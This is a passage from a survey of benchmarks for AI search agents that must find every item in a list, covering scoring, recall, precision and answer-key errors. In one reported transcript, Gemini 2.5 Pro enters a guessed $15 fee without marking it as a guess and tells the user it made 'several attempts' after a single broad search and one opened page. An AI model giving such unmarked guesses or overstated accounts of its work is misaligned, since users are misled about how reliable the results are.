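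Comparing agents on the same set of tables is at least fair, because table size is the same for all of them, but comparing strict success between benchmarks isn't. For example, Gemini Deep Research Agent's 66.1% on DeepSearchQA and o3's 5.1% on WideSearch mostly come from tasks of very different sizes, and DeepSearchQA includes questions with only one answer.

The score also depends on the number of attempts. With four attempts per task, o3's multi-agent setup produced at least one perfect table on 9.5% of tasks. A user would benefit only if they could tell which of the four tables was perfect, and that would take an answer key or a lot of checking.

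### Replies that fail on format

An agent can find every concert a task asks for and still score zero because of how it presents them. Wong and colleagues planned to test commercial "deep research" systems, but these often returned a long report with several tables rather than the one table the task required. The grader couldn't handle such replies, so the researchers tested the ordinary web-browsing modes of commercial assistants instead.

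Even occasional format failures can affect a comparison between agents. If an agent has an item F1 of 60% on the tables the program can read, and 10% of its replies are unreadable, its overall score is 54%. In WideSearch's single-agent tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.0%, a gap of only about seven points.

Zhu and colleagues read 50 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failed replies on GISA and classified the errors. Failures to follow instructions, such as incorrect table headers, were the largest single category, at 31.7%. Three kinds of search problems (weak queries, unfollowed links and unchecked conflicts between sources) together made up 49.2%.

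Whether a format failure deserves a zero depends on who will use the output. A program that loads the table into a database can't use a written report, but a person can copy the data out of one. A benchmark can serve both by reporting the share of unreadable replies and the score on the rest. Without the share of unreadable replies, a reader can't distinguish an agent that searches badly from one that ignores formatting instructions.

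### Rules or a model judge

GISA uses a program instead of a model judge to score answers. The agent must put its answer in a code block with tabs between the columns, but if the block is missing, the program tries to read the whole reply. It then converts headers and text to lowercase and removes spaces. It also strips commas and currency symbols from numbers, turns percentages into decimals, and rounds to at most six decimal places. Zhu and colleagues specify the column names, sort order, and rules for breaking ties in each question, which leaves less for the program to interpret.

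They give ordered lists two scores: an ordinary F1, which ignores order, and an order score of $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of items that match in sequence and $T$ is the combined length of both lists. They first considered rank-biased overlap, a standard way to compare rankings, but it can't handle the duplicates that agents sometimes return. If the key is A, B, C, D and the agent returns B, A, C, D, its F1 is 1.00. Only three items match in sequence (C, D and either A or B), so the order score is $6/8$, or 0.75.

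Grading by rules costs almost nothing and always gives the same reply the same score, but it will reject a correct answer if the rules don't cover its wording. GISA's program would mark "NYC" wrong if the answer key had "New York City", while a model judge would probably accept it.

Jeong also grades without a model judge but uses looser rules. Names can match if they share enough words, and a year matches any full date in that year, so an answer that is too vague, such as "2010" for February 4, 2010, can be accepted. Matching is strict for open-ended text cells, where Jeong reports that agents fail most often. Jeong attributes these failures to the difficulty of finding the right value, but some may be correct answers in different words.

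Wu and colleagues report two scores for each agent on VisSearch-Bench. Accuracy requires "all and only the required content", while the Process Score gives credit for each correct intermediate result. On the 68 tasks about sets of objects, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 8.8% and a Process Score of 44.1%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a higher accuracy (11.8%) but a Process Score of only 24.0%. The two agents' accuracy differed by only two tasks, so the Process Score is much better evidence about which agent got further.

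When a benchmark uses a model judge, the choice of judge affects the results. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, calls this choice a free parameter of the metric and recommends naming the judge and its provider beside every score. Wong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 by default, but EvalScope lets users choose any model. If the best and worst of the four judges in Wong and colleagues' test rejected 1.7% and 2.2% of correct cells, and these errors were independent, a perfect table with 100 judged cells would pass 18% of the time with the best judge and 11% with the worst.

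## What agents leave out when asked for everything, and whether single-answer scores predict it

When ByteDance released WideSearch in August 2025, the best agent got 5.1% of its tables completely right, and people working alone got 20%. Wong and colleagues tested models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well over a year old, so these scores don't show what agents can do today. But the researchers also recorded the agents' mistakes in detail, and some of the same mistakes appear on later benchmarks.

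### Missing cells and wrong cells

Every system that Wong and colleagues tested had lower recall than precision on both the English and Chinese tasks. The table gives precision and recall for individual cells, in percent, for five of the models, each run first as a single agent and then as a team in WideSearch's multi-agent setup.

| Model | Precision, single agent | Recall, single agent | Precision, team | Recall, team |
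|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.4 | 55.3 | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 65.1 | 51.3 | 69.2 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0 | 48.0 | 66.6 | 54.8 |
| o3 | 62.8 | 49.8 | 67.2 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 57.1 | 41.0 |

These figures also give a rough idea of how long the agents' tables were. Dividing recall by precision cancels out the number of correct cells. If an agent returns $s$ cells and the key has $g$, this leaves

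$$\frac{s}{g} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

For o3 as a single agent, this comes to 0.79, or about 79 cells returned for every 100 in the key, of which about 50 were right and 29 wrong. The estimate is rough because the scores are averages over tables of very different sizes, and an unreadable reply counts as zero on both measures.

Wong and colleagues correctly conclude that inadequate recall is the main bottleneck, but a wrong cell lowers recall as much as a missing one does. o3 seems to have had more wrong cells (29) than missing ones (21), while DeepSeek-R1 had about 35 missing and 28 wrong. Working as a team mostly helped with the missing cells. Across all seven models, it raised recall by an average of 5.6 points and precision by 2.8.

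Transcripts of Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone show how both kinds of error arise. In one task, the agent had to list the top five universities in each of five subject areas, with their overall rankings, websites, application deadlines and fees. It ran one general search about the rankings and one for each subject area, but never searched for the deadlines or fees. In another, it had to give GDP growth for every country in sub-Saharan Africa from 2022 to 2024. It ran one broad search and opened one World Bank page, which had figures for the region as a whole. It then gave up and told the user it had made "several attempts".

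In other cases, the agent filled cells with wrong values. It entered a minimum grade point average of 3.0 for Harvard's civil engineering program, but the page it had found belonged to the University of Houston. When a search for the June 2025 entrance fee at Everglades National Park returned nothing, it entered $15. A user would probably notice an empty column of application deadlines, but nothing in the finished table marks the $15 as a guess.

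### Why repeated attempts rarely produced a perfect table

Wong and colleagues also had Kimi K2 attempt each task up to 128 times, and used the answer key to pick the best attempt. With 128 attempts, the best item F1 averaged nearly 80%, but fewer than 20% of the tasks had even one perfect table.

That second figure is surprisingly low. As a single agent, Kimi K2 produced a perfect table in 1.1% of its attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 1.1% chance of success, the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts would be

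$$1-(1-0.011)^{128} \approx 0.76.$$

The actual share was at most about a quarter of that. Kimi K2's few successes must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of tasks.

Obscure items could explain this. Suppose a list has 20 obscure items and the agent has a 10% chance of finding each one in any attempt. The chance of finding all 20 in one attempt is $0.1^{20}$, so 128 attempts make no practical difference. Merging the attempts would work better because different attempts might find different items, but it would also combine their errors, which someone would have to remove. Wong and colleagues picked the best table instead of merging them, so their experiment doesn't test merging.

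Repeated attempts helped more on DeepSearchQA, where the lists are much shorter. Gupta and colleagues report that Gemini Deep Research Agent got 67.2% of the questions fully correct with one sample, 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. These appear to be the shares of questions that at least one sample got right. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts were independent, two samples would have reached 89%.

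### What the comparison with people shows

The human success rate of 20% comes from only 20 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%. Even so, people did much better than the agents on whole rows, with an average row F1 of 69.2%, compared with 38.5% for the best agent setup, a team using Claude Sonnet 4. Participants could use any tool, including AI assistants, so the human scores reflect people working with software.

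Wong and colleagues claim that several people checking one another's work can achieve a success rate of nearly 100%. The claim is hard to test independently because the answer keys came from a similar process of cross-checking.

As a single agent, o3 averaged 13.3 searches and opened 5.8 pages per task, while people consulted an average of 44.1 pages. It is tempting to conclude that o3 failed because it stopped looking too soon. The transcripts show that this does happen, but the two averages can't show how often, for several reasons:

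- The page count for people comes from a separate study of 100 tasks, while o3's figures cover all 200.
- The agents' search tool returned summaries of pages along with the links, so o3 could use information from a page without opening it.
- The human figure includes pages that people opened only to double-check a fact.
- One page may contain hundreds of rows, while another contains none.

The models that searched most did not get the best results either. Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning mode on, averaged 22.1 searches and reached an item F1 of 48.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.2 searches and reached 57.9%. Doubao opened 1.1 pages per task and Claude opened 3.4, so what an agent does with its search results may matter more than how many searches it runs.

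### Stopping early and including too much

DeepSearchQA's grading lets readers compare omissions with additions. The table gives results, in percent, for five of the ten systems tested at the benchmark's launch. The figures for missing items are 100 minus the sum of the other three columns.

| System | Fully correct | Some items found, some missing | All items found, plus extras | Nothing correct |
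|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 12.6 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 20.1 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 40.4 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0 | 21.2 | 4.2 | 50.7 |

All ten systems missed correct items more often than they found every correct item but added wrong ones. But the second kind of failure was more prominent among the best agents. It made up 30% of failures for Gemini Deep Research Agent, compared with 6% for Claude 4.5 Opus. This is partly because an agent has to find every correct item before a reply can count as this kind of failure. As agents get better at finding items, more of their remaining errors are likely to come from including wrong ones.

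Gupta and colleagues give an example of an agent that stopped early. The task was to list major US airports whose punctuality ranking had improved from 2023 to 2024 and whose on-time rate fell within a certain range. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped without getting the full list. Gemini Deep Research Agent found the same data but kept looking at other sources, and its answer was partially correct.

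Another question asks which botanists with papers in one section of Oxford's Sherardian Library never held the Sherardian professorship of botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't filter it correctly. Gupta and colleagues call this a failure of the stopping criterion, but more searching wouldn't have helped, because the agent already had the candidates and needed to check whether each one had held the professorship.

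They also attribute part of the gap between F1 and full correctness to obscure items that agents miss. That is plausible, but they don't break down the missing items by how well documented each one is. A benchmark about academic papers provides the best evidence that coverage falls as the task gets larger.

### Longer lists

*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find every computer science paper that meets a description. Its 1,111 queries each have between 5 and 200 correct papers, and all the agents search the same collection. The best specialized agent was PaperScout, which some of the same researchers had built. The last column below is a rough estimate that applies PaperScout's recall to a list in the middle of each range.

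| Correct papers for the query | Queries | PaperScout's recall | Papers found, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–25 | 457 | 0.405 | 6 of 15 |
| 26–50 | 218 | 0.371 | 14 of 38 |
| 51–100 | 225 | 0.304 | 23 of 76 |
| 101–150 | 130 | 0.281 | 35 of 126 |
| 151–200 | 81 | 0.278 | 49 of 176 |

PaperScout found more papers when there were more to find, but its recall fell by almost a third. Two other agents, PaSa and SPAR, had a similar decline. PaperScout's recall within its first 100 results also fell between the first and third rows for all four kinds of query in the benchmark, so the kind of query doesn't explain the decline. When a query has more than 100 correct papers, that measure would fall even for a perfect agent, because 100 results can't include them all.

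The answer keys contain errors too. Pan and colleagues built them by merging results from several search engines, following citations, and having language models judge each paper's title and abstract. Experts then checked 150 of the accepted papers and agreed that 129 (86%) fully matched the query. An agent that correctly left out only the other 14% would have a recall of about 0.86, still far above PaperScout's overall 0.352.

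The agents had the most trouble with queries that exclude something. One query was, in effect, for papers on remote replication but not local replication, which are two ways of copying data between storage systems. All three agents seem to have treated "local replication" as something to search for, and none found any of the eight correct papers. Following citations can make this worse, because papers on the excluded topic tend to cite others on the same topic. An agent can then find hundreds of related papers and still miss the ones the user wanted.

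### When the agent must first solve a puzzle

In DeepWideSearch, the agent has to identify someone or something from clues before it can fill in the table. The best system, which used the search-agent framework WebSailor with Claude Sonnet 4, had an average success rate of 2.39% over four runs. Lan and colleagues are referring to this one system when they write that the most advanced agents achieve "only 2.39% average success rate". The average over all eight agents was 0.75%.

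The agents were much better at solving the puzzle than at filling in the table. WebSailor with GPT-5 identified the right subject in 74.3% of attempts, compared with 58.4% for GPT-5 without tools, but it completed only 0.34% of the tables. Only three of the eight agents had higher F1 on both rows and cells than the same model answering from memory, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both measures in all three frameworks than it did without tools.

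Lan and colleagues identify four causes. Some agents hit an error and returned an empty table instead of trying another approach. Some identified the right subject, then filled in the table from memory. Others found a relevant page but didn't read all of it, or relied on a summary that left out details. In about 25% of cases, the agent had collected more text than its model could handle at once. A single-answer question is less likely to cause this last problem, because an agent can discard a candidate once it fails a clue, whereas an agent filling in a table has to keep every correct row until the end.

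### How newer models compare

ScholarQuest also has a smaller set of 100 queries, and researchers with PhD-level training checked its answer keys by hand. Pan and colleagues used this set to compare more recent models, giving each the same tools and at most 15 rounds of searching.

| Model | Recall, all results | Recall, first 50 results | Tool calls per query | Papers considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
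| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.648 | 0.334 | 64.3 | 1,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.415 | 0.296 | 32.4 | 419 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.395 | 0.249 | 49.3 | 645 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.361 | 0.216 | 38.6 | 629 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0.357 | 0.239 | 60.6 | 463 |
| PaperScout-4B | 0.291 | 0.204 | 45.8 | 418 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.280 | 0.215 | 51.2 | 319 |

GPT-5.6 Sol missed about a third of the papers, though it found more than twice the share that PaperScout did. It used short queries, averaging three words compared with Gemini's five, and tried many different wordings. Each search found an average of 17 new papers, compared with seven for Gemini.

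GPT-5.6 Sol leads Gemini by 23 points of recall when all results count but by only four when just the first 50 do, so most of its advantage comes from later results. That advantage would matter a lot to someone writing a systematic review but little to someone who wanted a few good papers.

These scores overstate the models' performance in two ways. Recall does not penalize irrelevant papers, so a model that considers more than a thousand candidates has an advantage that F1 would reduce. Pan and colleagues also excluded queries on which a run failed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on six, and counting those as zero would lower its recall to 0.61. Its recall was 0.817 on queries about a particular task or dataset but 0.405 on queries with exclusions, and the latter would fall to 0.34 if failed runs counted as zero.

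Other recent benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether the launch findings still hold. For one agent in Jeong's tests on the Korean web, wrong values were a bigger problem than missing items. On VisSearch-Bench, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 fully solved only about a tenth of the tasks about sets of objects. So perfect outputs were still rare on some hard tasks in 2026, but agents may no longer fail mainly because they miss most of the items.

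Single-answer scores have also risen. Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6 was 83.7%. A score like that is evidence that an agent is also good at making complete lists only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated.

### Do single-answer scores predict exhaustive ones?

The simplest test would be to compare how the same large set of agents ranks on BrowseComp and on an exhaustive-answer benchmark. Haas and Basu Mallick report such a pair of scores for Gemini Deep Research, 59.2% on BrowseComp and 66.1% on DeepSearchQA, but one agent isn't enough to compare rankings. The higher DeepSearchQA score also doesn't show that lists are easier, because BrowseComp excluded questions that the models of the time could answer, and some DeepSearchQA questions have only one answer.

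Adding scores from other companies would create a different problem, because the same model can do well on one exhaustive-answer benchmark and badly on another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best of the systems Zhu and colleagues tested on GISA, with an F1 of about 65% on both sets and tables. On DeepSearchQA its F1 was 27.9%, and it came ninth out of ten. The questions differ, but a gap that large probably also reflects differences in tools, search budgets and graders. If one model's results can vary this much between two list benchmarks, a gap between results on BrowseComp and a list benchmark might be weak evidence about how short answers differ from lists.

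A comparison within one study avoids some of these problems. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, tested nine small search systems on WideSearch and on seven older single-answer benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The number at the end of most system names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| System | Single-answer average | Rank | WideSearch item F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
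| ASearcher-7B, single agent | 61.0 | 1= | 16.5 | 8 |
| AgentFlow-7B, team | 61.0 | 1= | 28.7 | 3 |
| WideSeek-R1-4B, team | 59.0 | 3 | 40.0 | 1 |
| OWL-8B, team | 57.2 | 4 | 20.2 | 6 |
| SingleSeek-R1-4B, single agent | 57.0 | 5 | 28.1 | 4 |
| Search-R1-7B, single agent | 55.4 | 6 | 15.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, team | 51.3 | 7 | 31.2 | 2 |
| MiroFlow-8B, team | 50.0 | 8 | 23.7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, single agent | 48.3 | 9 | 20.1 | 7 |

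Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and $n$ is the number of systems, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is 0.16, so the single-answer ranking barely predicts the WideSearch ranking. ASearcher ties for first place on single answers but comes second to last on WideSearch, and the Qwen3-4B team rises from seventh to second. The difference between teams and single agents doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because the correlation is also weak within each group, at 0.3 among the five teams and 0 among the four single agents.

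Nine systems are too few to settle the question, since a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7 could easily produce this result. The single-answer questions are also much easier than BrowseComp's, and these models are far smaller than the ones people usually compare on it. The result is a good reason not to assume the two abilities are correlated, but it doesn't show that BrowseComp scores are uninformative about frontier models.

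DeepWideSearch allows a closer comparison because each agent solves a puzzle to identify a subject and fills in a table about it in the same run, with the same tools and budget. Across the eight agents that Lan and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy in identifying the subject and item F1 is 0.69. Some of that correlation is built in because, for example, an agent that identifies the wrong badminton player will fill its table with the wrong tournaments.

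On the 135 questions that Lan and colleagues adapted from WideSearch, agents identified the right subject 88.4% of the time, but their average item F1 was 33.5%. Even if they scored zero on every table where they had the wrong subject, their average on the others would be only $33.5/0.884$, or 38%. Being able to find one hidden fact was therefore necessary for these tasks but far from sufficient.

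### Do the same improvements help both?

Experiments that change one part of a system and measure both kinds of score provide better evidence than rankings. Four of the systems in the table start from the same model, Qwen3-4B, and differ only in whether the model had extra training and whether it worked as a team. Xu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the system when its final answer matched the key. In the team version, one agent splits the task into parts and assigns them to up to ten others at once, and all of them share the reward.

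| Change | Gain in WideSearch item F1 | Gain in single-answer average |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, single agent | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Extra training, team | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| From single agent to team, without extra training | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| From single agent to team, with extra training | 11.9 | 2.0 |

Training helped about equally with single-answer questions and tables, while working as a team helped much more with tables. This makes sense because a table with 50 rows is easier to split into parts than a question about one person's birthplace. Two systems could therefore have similar single-answer scores and very different WideSearch scores, and the main difference between them may be how they organize the work rather than how well they search.

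The equal gains from training don't show that learning to make tables improves single-answer search, because half the training examples were questions with short answers. Those could account for the whole improvement on the single-answer benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also trained versions on tables alone and on short answers alone, using the same total number of examples. They compared these with the mixed version only on WideSearch, so whether table examples help with single answers is still an open question. The mixed version did best on all three WideSearch measures, so replacing half the table examples with single-answer questions made the system better at tables.

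The trained team also made better use of extra agents. Without training, Qwen3-4B improved at first as the team grew but got worse at ten agents, probably because the lead agent couldn't reconcile their conflicting replies. The trained version kept improving. Neither produced many complete tables, and even the trained team had a strict success rate of only 0.4%, so the gains were in how much of each table it filled in correctly.

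*A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves how the work is organized without retraining the model. The system first searches for the items that belong in the table and lists them as rows in a task list. It then turns each row into a separate search request, sends the requests to several agents in batches, and merges the results. If the merged table has gaps, the system searches again to fill them. It also records which ways of dividing earlier tasks worked well.

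An agent that tracks its targets only in its conversation history can forget some and search for others twice. The written list helps because the program can check whether a row, say row 37, is still empty. It doesn't help with items the first search missed, because they never get a row.

According to its abstract, A-MapReduce raises average item F1 by 5.11 to 17.50 points over strong alternatives and takes 45.8% less time than comparable teams of agents. The introduction gives the F1 gain as 5.64 to 27.62 points. Both ranges are for exhaustive-answer benchmarks, and the method helps less with a question like the one about Plastic Man. It could assign a list of candidate characters to several agents and have each check the clues, but the hard part is thinking of Plastic Man as a candidate in the first place.

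## Cheaper ways to test coverage

If single-answer scores are a poor guide to coverage, researchers have to test coverage directly. Making complete answer keys by hand, as Wong and colleagues did, is expensive. Several cheaper designs avoid some or most of this work, but each leaves something untested.

### Counts, totals and maximums

A question can have a short answer that depends on a whole list. One DeepSearchQA question asks which EU country transported the least goods in total by air, sea, inland waterway, rail and road in 2022. The agent must use figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and leave out countries on the Mediterranean and any that didn't use all five kinds of transport. Of the 27 members, 19 have no Mediterranean coast, and five of those are landlocked. This leaves up to 14 countries and 70 figures, but the answer is one country's name, which a model judge can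 check for less than a cent.

*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark about large workplace archives, uses short answers throughout. Its finance archive has 5,966 documents and about 117 million tokens. Each of the 39 questions about that archive has a single number as its answer, and a program grades responses by exact match.

These methods reduce the work of grading, but to write the key, someone still has to compile the list and count its items. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that such keys can be wrong in the same ways as lists. The key takes little work only when a program can compute it. For example, *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) includes a question about how often an agent performed each type of action in a log of 150 steps, and a program can get the correct counts directly from the log.

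That example also shows why a wrong count is hard to interpret. One memory system left out the first 18 steps and got the counts wrong for five of the eight action types. It reported 18 "examine" actions when there were five. Missing steps can't raise a count, so this error must have come from the counting. *Oolong* (2025) tests counting and similar tasks on text that the model receives in full, with no searching required. GPT-5 scored 85.6% on the synthetic version with 8,000 tokens of input and 46.4% with 128,000. An agent could therefore find every item and still report the wrong number.

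The opposite mistake is harder to detect. Suppose 10 items meet a condition, and an agent misses two of them and includes two that don't qualify. Its count is still 10, so it gets full credit even though its precision and recall are both 0.80.

Such coincidences needn't be rare. Suppose that an agent working on long lists misses two items on average and adds two false ones on average, and that the two numbers vary independently, each following a Poisson distribution. The chance that they are equal is

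$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!}\right)^2 \approx 0.21.$$

The agent would get 21% of the counts right, but its list would be error-free only 1.8% of the time. About nine in ten of its correct counts would come from lists with errors.

A total is harder to match by accident, because the missing items and the false ones would have to add up to the same amount. But any margin for rounding weakens the test. If the grader accepts totals within 5%, an agent can leave out several small items and still pass.

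Questions about the highest or lowest value are weak tests of coverage for a different reason: an agent can answer them without finding every item. An agent that finds a random 60% of the items has a 60% chance of finding the one with the highest value, and a better chance if that item is also the best known. It may also be able to rule out some items without looking up their values, as a sensible agent would with Germany in the transport question. An agent that picked one of the 14 countries at random would be right 7% of the time, whereas a random guess at which of the 14 belong on a list would be right about once in 16,000 attempts.

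Gupta and colleagues found the opposite problem on the transport question. Gemini Deep Research Agent identified every country that met the conditions, but it got no credit because it couldn't find the exact quantities, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly.

Asking for several summaries of the same list, such as the count, the total and the lowest value, would make accidental matches rarer. The extra answers would take little work once someone had compiled the list.

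### Collections whose contents are known

Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) point out in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* that recall depends on the number of relevant documents, which is typically unknown in large, changing collections. One workaround is to fix the collection and decide in advance what counts as the full set of relevant documents.

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the passages of a single document as the full set of items the agent must find. It uses 120 Wikipedia articles, averaging 46 passages each, and 80 surveys of machine learning research, averaging 103. The agent receives the topic and the abstract, and has ten rounds of up to ten queries to find the rest. The search tool represents each query and passage as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and returns every passage whose similarity to the query exceeds 0.65.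 The score is the share of passages the agent has retrieved by the end.

The answer key comes with the document, as it does with an inverted question. A program filtered about 4.8 million Wikipedia articles by length, quality and number of links. Researchers reviewed 35 groups of topics and kept 15. Nobody had to search for missing items, and grading is automatic.

The best results were 42.5% of passages on Wikipedia, from OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, and 29.2% on the surveys, from Gemini 2.0 Flash. All six models that Kim and colleagues tested were small or are now well behind the best available, so these figures don't show what current agents can do. The comparisons within the experiment are more useful:

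- **What the agent sees of its earlier work.** GPT-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages when it saw its full search history, and 42.5% when it saw each retrieved passage only once. The full history grew much longer, and agents that saw it soon began to repeat similar queries.
- **Whether the agent knows where the gaps are.** When the agent also saw an outline of the article with the missing passages marked, GPT-oss-20b reached 50.8%, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 57.6%.
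- **Which article it is working on.** Differences between articles accounted for 71% of the variation in Wikipedia scores, and differences between models for only 2%. The six models found 10% to 19% of the passages in biomedical articles but 40% to 68% in articles about cars.

A test with only a few topics could therefore give a very misleading score.

SeekerGym's main weakness is that it doesn't test precision, because the search tool can return only passages from the target article and the agent never has to reject an irrelevant one. The score also depends on the similarity threshold. For an article about the Maserati MC12, the same query about the car's acceleration and weight retrieves three passages at a threshold of 0.60, one at 0.65 and none at 0.70. Some passages may be impossible to retrieve with any reasonable query, which would help explain why even agents given the outline missed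 so many.

Covering an article is also different from covering its topic. An agent gets no credit for raising an important question that the article doesn't address.

### Whether agents know what they have missed

In SeekerGym, Kim and colleagues tested whether models could judge how complete a search was, without requiring agents to decide when to stop. They gave each model a random selection of an article's passages and asked it to estimate what share of the article they made up. Because they knew the true share, they could use conformal prediction to calculate how wide a margin each model's estimates needed for the true share to fall within it 90% of the time.

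The table gives the results for Wikipedia. $R^2$ measures how well the estimates track the true shares. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value means the estimates were worse than always guessing the average. The last column shows 1, the highest estimate a model can give, minus the margin.

| Model | $R^2$ | Margin needed | Highest share it could vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.43 | ±0.38 | 0.62 |
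| GPT-oss-20b | 0.08 | ±0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | ±0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | ±0.56 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | ±0.57 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.55 | ±0.74 | 0.26 |

The true shares were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered "half" would need a margin of about 0.45. Only GPT-oss-120b clearly did better than that. All six models overestimated the share when they had seen almost nothing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often judged a search nearly complete when most of the article was missing.

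Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop once its estimate minus the margin reaches a chosen level. With these margins, the rule would be of little use to someone who wanted 90% of the information. Even if GPT-oss-120b were certain it had found everything, subtracting its margin would leave only 62%, so the agent would search until its budget ran out.

The tests of the rule did not include live searches. They used random selections of passages, while a real agent tends to find the easy passages first, which might make its estimates better or worse. The results still suggest that an agent's statement that its search is complete is weak evidence, at least for models like these.

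### Converting existing collections

Samuel and colleagues built CoverageBench out of seven existing test collections, which already had documents, topics and some relevance judgments. To measure coverage, they also needed a list of the separate pieces of information that a full answer should include, which retrieval researchers call nuggets, and a record of which documents contain each one. They got these in different ways:

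- **Reports and long answers.** Three collections from TREC tasks already had nuggets. For two of these, a language model worked out which documents contained them.
- **Conversations.** In another collection, each topic was a series of related questions. Samuel and colleagues removed the repetitive and irrelevant ones and treated each remaining question as a nugget.
- **Fair representation.** One collection labeled its documents by region and popularity. For a topic on architecture, the nuggets became categories such as South America and Southern Africa.
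- **News summaries.** Two collections came with human-written summaries, which earlier researchers had already turned into sets of smaller questions.

The result is 334 topics, averaging 6 to 30 nuggets each, depending on the collection. The method mainly requires computing time for the language model, whose judgments are imperfect. On one TREC collection, the model flagged 90% of the documents that the original assessors had considered relevant, but 31% of the documents it flagged were not among them. If those are mistakes, a system can get credit for information it didn't find.

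Samuel and colleagues then tested six search setups and measured the share of nuggets covered by the first 20 results. The best setup averaged 70%. Coverage didn't always improve with relevance. On one collection, reordering the results left a standard relevance score almost unchanged, at 0.82, but lowered coverage from 84% to 79%.

CoverageBench tests search systems, so it leaves out much of what an agent does. An agent can search again when something is missing, or find a fact and then omit it from its answer. The benchmark's list of nuggets may also be incomplete, since many come from summaries or from documents that earlier systems found.

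*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) is closer to an exhaustive-answer benchmark. Each of its 362 queries requires finding every entity that meets a condition in a fixed collection of text, and the relevant evidence can make up as little as 0.85% of that text. Each query still needs its own annotations, because fixing the collection doesn't identify the matching entities. This takes less work than searching the open web, mainly because the collection is finite.

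### Scoring recall on a hidden sample

A benchmark builder who can't compile a complete list may still be able to estimate recall from a partial one. Suppose the task is to list every independent bookshop in Portugal, and the builder has confirmed 50 of them. The agent isn't told which 50. If its list includes 40 of those 50, its estimated recall is 0.80.

If the 50 are a random sample of all the bookshops, the standard error is

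$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 percentage points. The agent's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. That is too imprecise to compare two agents on one question, but a benchmark averages over many. With 50 such questions, each with its own random sample, this source of error falls to 0.8 points. The formula also overstates the error when the sample makes up most of the list. If there were only 60 bookshops, the standard error would be about 2.3 points.

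The builder can confirm each known item with only a few lookups, and grading only requires matching names. A partial answer key is also easier to keep accurate than a complete one, because a new bookshop doesn't make it wrong, and if a shop closes, the builder can remove it without searching for others.

A hidden sample can't measure precision, though. Say the agent returned 140 bookshops, including 40 of the 50 in the sample. Its precision is 1.00 if the other 100 all exist and qualify, but 0.29 if it invented them all. Its measured recall is 0.80 in both cases. It could raise that recall to 1.00 by returning the name of every shop in Portugal.

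Agents do trade precision for recall in this way. *TaxoBench* (2026) measures how many expert-cited papers an agent can find. In the original tests, the best agent, o3, had a recall of 20.9% and an F1 of 24.4%. Three newer agents, tested with a more neutral description of the topic, reached a recall of up to 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, but their F1 was no more than 19.7%. Judged by recall alone, this would have looked like progress. However, some of the extra papers may have been relevant even though the experts didn't cite them, in which case F1 understates the newer agents' performance.

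The builder can estimate precision separately by checking a random sample of the items each agent returned. Checking 50 items takes little time, but someone has to repeat it for every new agent.

Known items are also usually the easy ones to find, so a test that uses only them tends to overstate recall. Suppose 60% of the bookshops are well known and the agent finds 90% of those, but only 30% of the rest. Its true recall is 0.66. If the builder took all 50 known shops from travel guides, the agent's measured recall would be about 0.90. This 24-point error is far larger than the sampling error, and taking more shops from the same guides wouldn't reduce it.

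An agent's recall can also be unfairly low if some of the known items don't belong on the list. Researchers often test literature search by checking whether an agent finds the papers that a published article cites. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that people systematically cite papers that aren't about the article's topic. An agent that correctly leaves those papers out gets a lower recall score.

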